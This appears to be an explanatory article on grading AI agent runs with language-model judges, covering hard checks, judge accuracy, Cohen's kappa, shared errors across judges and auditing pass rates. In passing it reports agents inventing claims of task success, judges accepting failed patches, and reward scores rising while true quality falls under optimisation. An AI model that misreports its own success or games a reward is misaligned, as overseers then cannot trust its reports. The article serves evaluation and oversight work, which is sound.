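The scenario judge receives the facts from the code checks without their verdicts, and it can't change them. Code also decides which criteria apply when the data are sufficient. A rule about what to do after a failed booking would apply only if the record contained a failed booking. The judge decides only when the question requires interpreting text, such as whether the caller changed her mind. If the judge decided whether every rule applied, one that was too easily persuaded could excuse a violation by declaring the rule irrelevant.

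Judges must cite a message or tool result for each verdict, and code confirms that the cited item exists. A judge that reports a broken rule must quote the rule exactly. These requirements prevent invented evidence, but a judge can still misread real evidence.

Mishra and colleagues tested the graders on nine pairs of calls that differed in one planted fault. When an agent invented a success, the scenario judge failed it for making an unsupported claim. All 36 verdicts on the four task faults were as expected, and so were all 15 ratings of the five conversation faults. But five of 12 ratings for other conversational qualities also changed. This may be a halo effect, or one fault may affect several qualities. Nobody has compared the judges with people who didn't know which model had produced each call.

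MTVA-Bench's overall score is the average of a task score and a conversation score, with no hard checks in the sense above. A call that scores 45 for the task and 100 for the conversation therefore gets 72.5, above the provisional pass mark of 70. Mishra and colleagues weight the two equally because a caller can have a bad experience even when the agent completes the task. They also publish both scores, so a developer can set a separate minimum for each.

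The averaging affects the ranking. GPT-5.6 Sol came first of seven models overall, with 73.9 points, but fifth on the coded checks of its actions, with 63.2. A model called electron came second overall, with 69.8, and first on the coded checks, with 70.8. Sol's lead therefore comes entirely from criteria scored by the judges, both of which ran on Claude Opus 5. Sol may well have handled the calls better, but the ranking depends on judges whose accuracy is unknown.

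The verifier built by Sun and colleagues is closer to a hard check. It ranks runs by the verdict they receive on the task's requirements and uses optional requirements only to break ties. A check that can't run never counts as a pass.

If a hard check has a veto, a bug in it can cause good runs to be rejected, however highly the judge scores them. A developer should therefore test the check on known good and bad runs before giving it a veto, and should review runs that the judge rates highly but the check rejects.

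### How safe is each use?

MTVA-Bench's scenario judge can also report rule violations that no criterion covers. Mishra and colleagues read 12 of these reports and found all 12 correct, including one about an agent that disclosed information before verifying the caller's identity. The sample is small, and the readers knew what the judge had reported. Still, a wrong report can do little damage if it only leads a person to look at the run.

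| Use | Evidence | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Finding runs to inspect | Mishra and colleagues confirmed 12 of 12 reports. When Advani let judges flag 10% of runs, the best one found only 13% of the false claims of success. | Inspect a random sample of the runs that the judge passed, too. |
| Scoring style | Mishra and colleagues' judge gave all 15 expected ratings for planted faults. Chang and colleagues' judges gave short, correct rationales only 1.54 out of 5. | Compare the scores with people's ratings, and keep them separate from the verdict on the action. |
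| Ranking distant systems | Bodhwani and colleagues' judge preferred the worse agent in 0.9% of pairs at least 10 points apart. | Confirm the size of the gap on a labelled sample. |
| Choosing between close versions | The same judge was wrong on 31% of pairs less than 10 points apart. | Use code, or label runs from both versions. |
| Approving transactions | Indirect: Li's judges accepted 40% to 66% of the median agent's failed patches. | Let code enforce limits and permissions. Let the judge stop a payment but never release one. |
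| Supplying a training reward | Indirect: when developers optimise a model against a fixed reward model, true quality eventually falls while the score keeps rising. | Include hard checks in the reward, and label new runs after every round. |

The safeguard for transactions is based on the difference in cost between accepting an improper payment and stopping a proper one. Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 payments that satisfy every coded rule, but 20 are improper for a reason that only a reader would notice. Suppose also that a judge accepts 30% of improper payments and stops 5% of proper ones. It stops 14 of the 20 improper payments and 49 of the 980 proper ones, so a person has 63 payments to review instead of 1,000. Six improper payments still go through. Whether that is acceptable depends on their size, so the company might have a person review every payment above a certain amount.

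In training, the developer should stop if the judge's score rises while success on freshly labelled runs doesn't.

### How accurate is a judge on specific criteria?

Koc and colleagues had people repeat 290 of the ShellBench judge's decisions without seeing its verdicts. Each decision concerned one narrow criterion, such as whether the answer names the file behind a budget. The people produced usable labels for 278 of the decisions. Each label was the majority vote or, if only one person had graded the decision, that person's verdict.

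| | People: criterion met | People: not met | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: pass | 186 | 12 | 198 |
| Judge: fail | 16 | 64 | 80 |
| Total | 202 | 76 | 278 |

The judge agreed with the people on 250 decisions, or 89.9%. But both passed most items, so they would often have agreed by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If the judge and the people had handed out their passes and fails at random in the same proportions, they would have agreed on

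(198/278) × (202/278) + (80/278) × (76/278) = 0.596

of the items. Kappa is the share of the remaining room for agreement that they achieved:

κ = (0.899 − 0.596) / (1 − 0.596) = 0.75

This is good evidence that the judge can apply narrow criteria, but its passes were more reliable than its fails. 6% of passes were wrong, compared with 20% of fails. On safety criteria, people rejected three of the judge's 84 passes and seven of its 17 fails.

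The sample contains a larger share of fails than the benchmark does, so 89.9% isn't the judge's accuracy on ShellBench as a whole. Across the full benchmark, safety criteria passed 94.0% of the time. If the error rates from the sample hold, 1,000 safety verdicts would include 940 passes, about 34 of them wrong, and 60 fails, about 25 of them wrong. The judge would be right 94% of the time but would catch only 35 of 69 real violations. This estimate is imprecise because the sample contains only three wrong passes and seven wrong fails. Still, these errors suggest that a developer should treat a fail on a safety criterion as a reason to look at the run rather than as an established violation.

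Koc and colleagues didn't have people grade whole runs. A run has to meet every criterion to pass, so small errors add up. If a judge wrongly fails 2% of the criteria that a run meets, and its errors are independent, it will fail a perfect run with eight criteria about 15% of the time (1 − 0.98⁸).

### Giving the judge tools

A paper by You and colleagues distinguishes tools that collect evidence, such as a file reader, from tools that verify an answer, such as a program that checks a proof. Sun and colleagues' verifier uses both kinds in a copy of the environment as the agent left it. To measure the benefit, they compared the verifier with a judge using the same model, GPT-5.6 Luna, that scored only the text of each run.

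The text-only judge and the verifier each chose one of five runs on 36 tasks where some runs passed and others failed. The judge chose a passing run on 24 tasks, and the verifier did so on 30. The judge had trouble telling runs apart. Of its 180 scores, 139 fell between 0.45 and 0.55, and the median gap between its top two scores on a task was 0.049.

The comparison may overstate how well the verifier did. A method got credit if it ranked a passing run first or tied for first, and the verifier's verdicts have only five levels, so it could produce ties more easily than a judge with finely graded scores. Another text-only judge, which used the probabilities DeepSeek V4 Flash assigned to each score, reportedly succeeded on about 28 of the 36 tasks.

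Sun and colleagues also let an agent use the verifier's feedback while it was working. The agent completed 73 of 87 command-line tasks, compared with 63 without the feedback. But the verifier could send the agent back to work up to three times, and runs took about ten times as long, so some of the gain may come from the extra work.

### Full records or summaries

Records of long runs are expensive for a judge to read, so developers often shorten them. In *Do Verifier Judgments Survive Abstraction?*, Sheshanarayana and Goli (2026) gave seven models the full records of runs from four benchmarks, then shorter versions of the same records. They counted the cases where a model judged the full record correctly but gave a wrong verdict, or no usable verdict, on the shorter one.

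| Change to the record | Correct verdicts lost |
|---|---|
| Several steps appear as one action | 31.0% |
| Another agent's part of the work is hidden | 30.9% |
| A marker replaces the earlier history | 20.3% |

These figures combine four ways of prompting the judge, which failed differently. When the steps were grouped, judges that gave a verdict directly lost 16.4%, nearly all because the new verdict was wrong. Judges that first had to assess whether the evidence was sufficient lost 34.5%, but mostly because they declined to decide, and only 10.6% became wrong. A developer who can send undecided runs to a person may prefer the judge that assesses the evidence first, despite its higher total. Judges that could request the hidden steps still lost 25.0%.

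Restoring the missing part of the record recovered 85.5% of the lost verdicts. In a smaller test with two models and two benchmarks, asking the judges again with the same shortened record recovered 23% to 33%, restoring only the names of the actions recovered 34% to 54%, and restoring the exact record recovered 74% to 82%. Missing evidence therefore explains much of the loss, but the judges' inconsistency probably explains some of it, because many verdicts recovered without any new information.

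Sheshanarayana and Goli counted only verdicts that were initially correct. Shortening the record may also have corrected some wrong verdicts, so the percentages don't measure the overall fall in accuracy. The version with a marker removes history without summarising it, so a good summary might do less harm.

Even with the full record, judges can be inaccurate. When asked directly, Gemini 3.7 Flash had a balanced accuracy of 57% on ATBench, a set of safe and unsafe agent runs on which guessing would score 50%. A developer who shortens records to save money should keep the originals so the judge or a person can check them when a verdict matters.

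### Why several judges can be wrong together

A panel of judges helps if its members make different mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested whether they do, using 5,003 grading decisions that people had also made. The graded work included student essays, chemistry answers, chatbot replies and dialogues, but no agent runs.

Rao and Callison-Burch compared three language-model judges (GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash) with Jev, a classifier that returns a probability for each permitted answer and writes no explanation. They took Jev's 12 most confident errors from each of seven datasets, 84 in all, and looked up the three language models' verdicts on the same items. Despite the difference in design, 242 of the 252 verdicts (96.0%) matched Jev's wrong answer.

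Some overlap would occur anyway, because judges may share a general tendency, such as grading essays too harshly. Rao and Callison-Burch estimated this overlap from how often each judge gave the same wrong answer to other items with the same criterion and correct label. By that estimate, the judges would have repeated 50.3% of Jev's errors if the errors had been independent. The result was similar for a second classifier, Perplexity's Decider. The judges repeated 86.5% of its confident errors, compared with an estimated 47.9% if the errors had been independent. More expensive models from the same three companies did only a little better.

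Some of these errors may be reasonable readings that the judges share but most human raters rejected. On datasets with several human raters, the raters had disagreed about 62 of Jev's 72 confident errors. The most confident errors are also an extreme subset of Jev's errors. Across all of Jev's errors, the judges' repeat rate was 9 to 34 points above the estimate for independent errors, depending on the dataset.

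Shared errors make agreement between judges much less informative. Suppose two judges are each right about 80% of runs.

| Invented figures | Independent errors | 90% of errors shared |
|---|---|---|
| Both judges are right | 64% | 78% |
| Both judges are wrong | 4% | 18% |
| The judges disagree | 32% | 4% |
| Verdict is right when they agree | 94% | 81% |

If two judges' errors are independent, their agreement raises confidence in the verdict from 80% to 94%. If they share 90% of their errors, it raises confidence by only one point. Reviewing their disagreements would also reveal only 10% of each judge's errors, instead of 80%.

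No panel of judges that Rao and Callison-Burch tried was significantly more accurate than its best member, and Bodhwani and colleagues got a similar result when they averaged four judges. Rao and Callison-Burch also simulated a cheaper arrangement, in which a classifier decides the items it is confident about and passes the rest to a language model. This saved more than half the cost on most datasets, but accuracy rose by at most 2.7 points over the best single judge, even when they used the correct answers to set the confidence threshold. To catch the errors that judges share, a developer needs a different source of evidence, such as a state check, a test or human review.

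### Auditing a judge's pass rate

A developer can correct a judge's pass rate by having people label some of the runs. Suppose a judge passes 800 of 1,000 runs. Reviewers who haven't seen its verdicts check 100 randomly chosen passes and 100 randomly chosen failures. They find that the judge was wrong about 15 of the passes and 20 of the failures.

So about 85% of the runs that the judge passed really succeeded, as did 20% of those it failed. The estimated success rate is

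0.80 × 0.85 + 0.20 × 0.20 = 0.72

or 72%, not 80%. The 95% margin of error is about

1.96 × √(0.80² × 0.85 × 0.15/100 + 0.20² × 0.20 × 0.80/100) = 0.058

or 6 points either way, so the true rate probably lies between 66% and 78%. Simply averaging the results of the 200 checks would give 52.5%, which is far too low, because the judge's failures make up half of the checked runs but only a fifth of all runs.

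Applied to all 1,000 runs, the audit gives the following estimates.

| Estimated runs | Really succeeded | Really failed |
|---|---|---|
| Judge passes (800) | 680 | 120 |
| Judge fails (200) | 40 | 160 |

Only 15% of the runs the judge passes are failures, but it passes 120 of the 280 failed runs, a false acceptance rate of 43%. A developer who reports one of these figures should say which it is.

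The judge is useful here for finding failures. Of the runs it marked as failed, 80% are real failures, compared with 28% of runs picked at random. It does less to improve the estimate of the success rate. Checking 200 randomly chosen runs without a judge would give a margin of error of 6.2 points, only slightly worse than the audit's 5.8. Since most of the uncertainty comes from the runs the judge passed, checking about 156 of those and 44 it failed would reduce the margin to about 5 points.

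An audit of this size is too small to compare two versions of an agent that perform similarly. If the developer audits each version separately in this way, the margin of error on the difference is about 8 points. Detecting a smaller improvement would take more labels, preferably on the same tasks for both versions, so that differences between tasks don't add to the uncertainty.

### When to repeat the audit and what to report

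The developer should repeat the audit whenever the agent's model, program or instructions change, because using old error rates can make the estimate worse, as it did for Li's coding agents. The developer should also repeat it when the judge's model, its prompt, the rubric, the record it receives or the mix of tasks changes. If the developer uses the judge's scores to train the agent or rewrite its instructions, every round needs fresh labels.

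An audit can also go out of date even when the developer has changed nothing. Rao and Callison-Burch warn that later requests under the same model name may return different verdicts, because most of the names they used don't specify a fixed version. Regrading a small set of labelled runs every month would reveal a large change in the judge, but detecting a change in the agent's mistakes requires labels on new runs.

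A developer who publishes a judge's score should also give the judge's model and prompt, the date, and a description of the record the judge received. The developer should explain how it chose the runs to audit, who labelled them, and whether the labellers could see the judge's verdicts. It should give counts as well as percentages, report undecided runs separately, and keep the results of hard checks apart from the judge's scores. In the example, the developer would report that the judge passed 80% of runs, that 15 of 100 audited passes and 20 of 100 audited failures were wrong, and that the estimated success rate is 72%, with a 95% interval of 66% to 78%.
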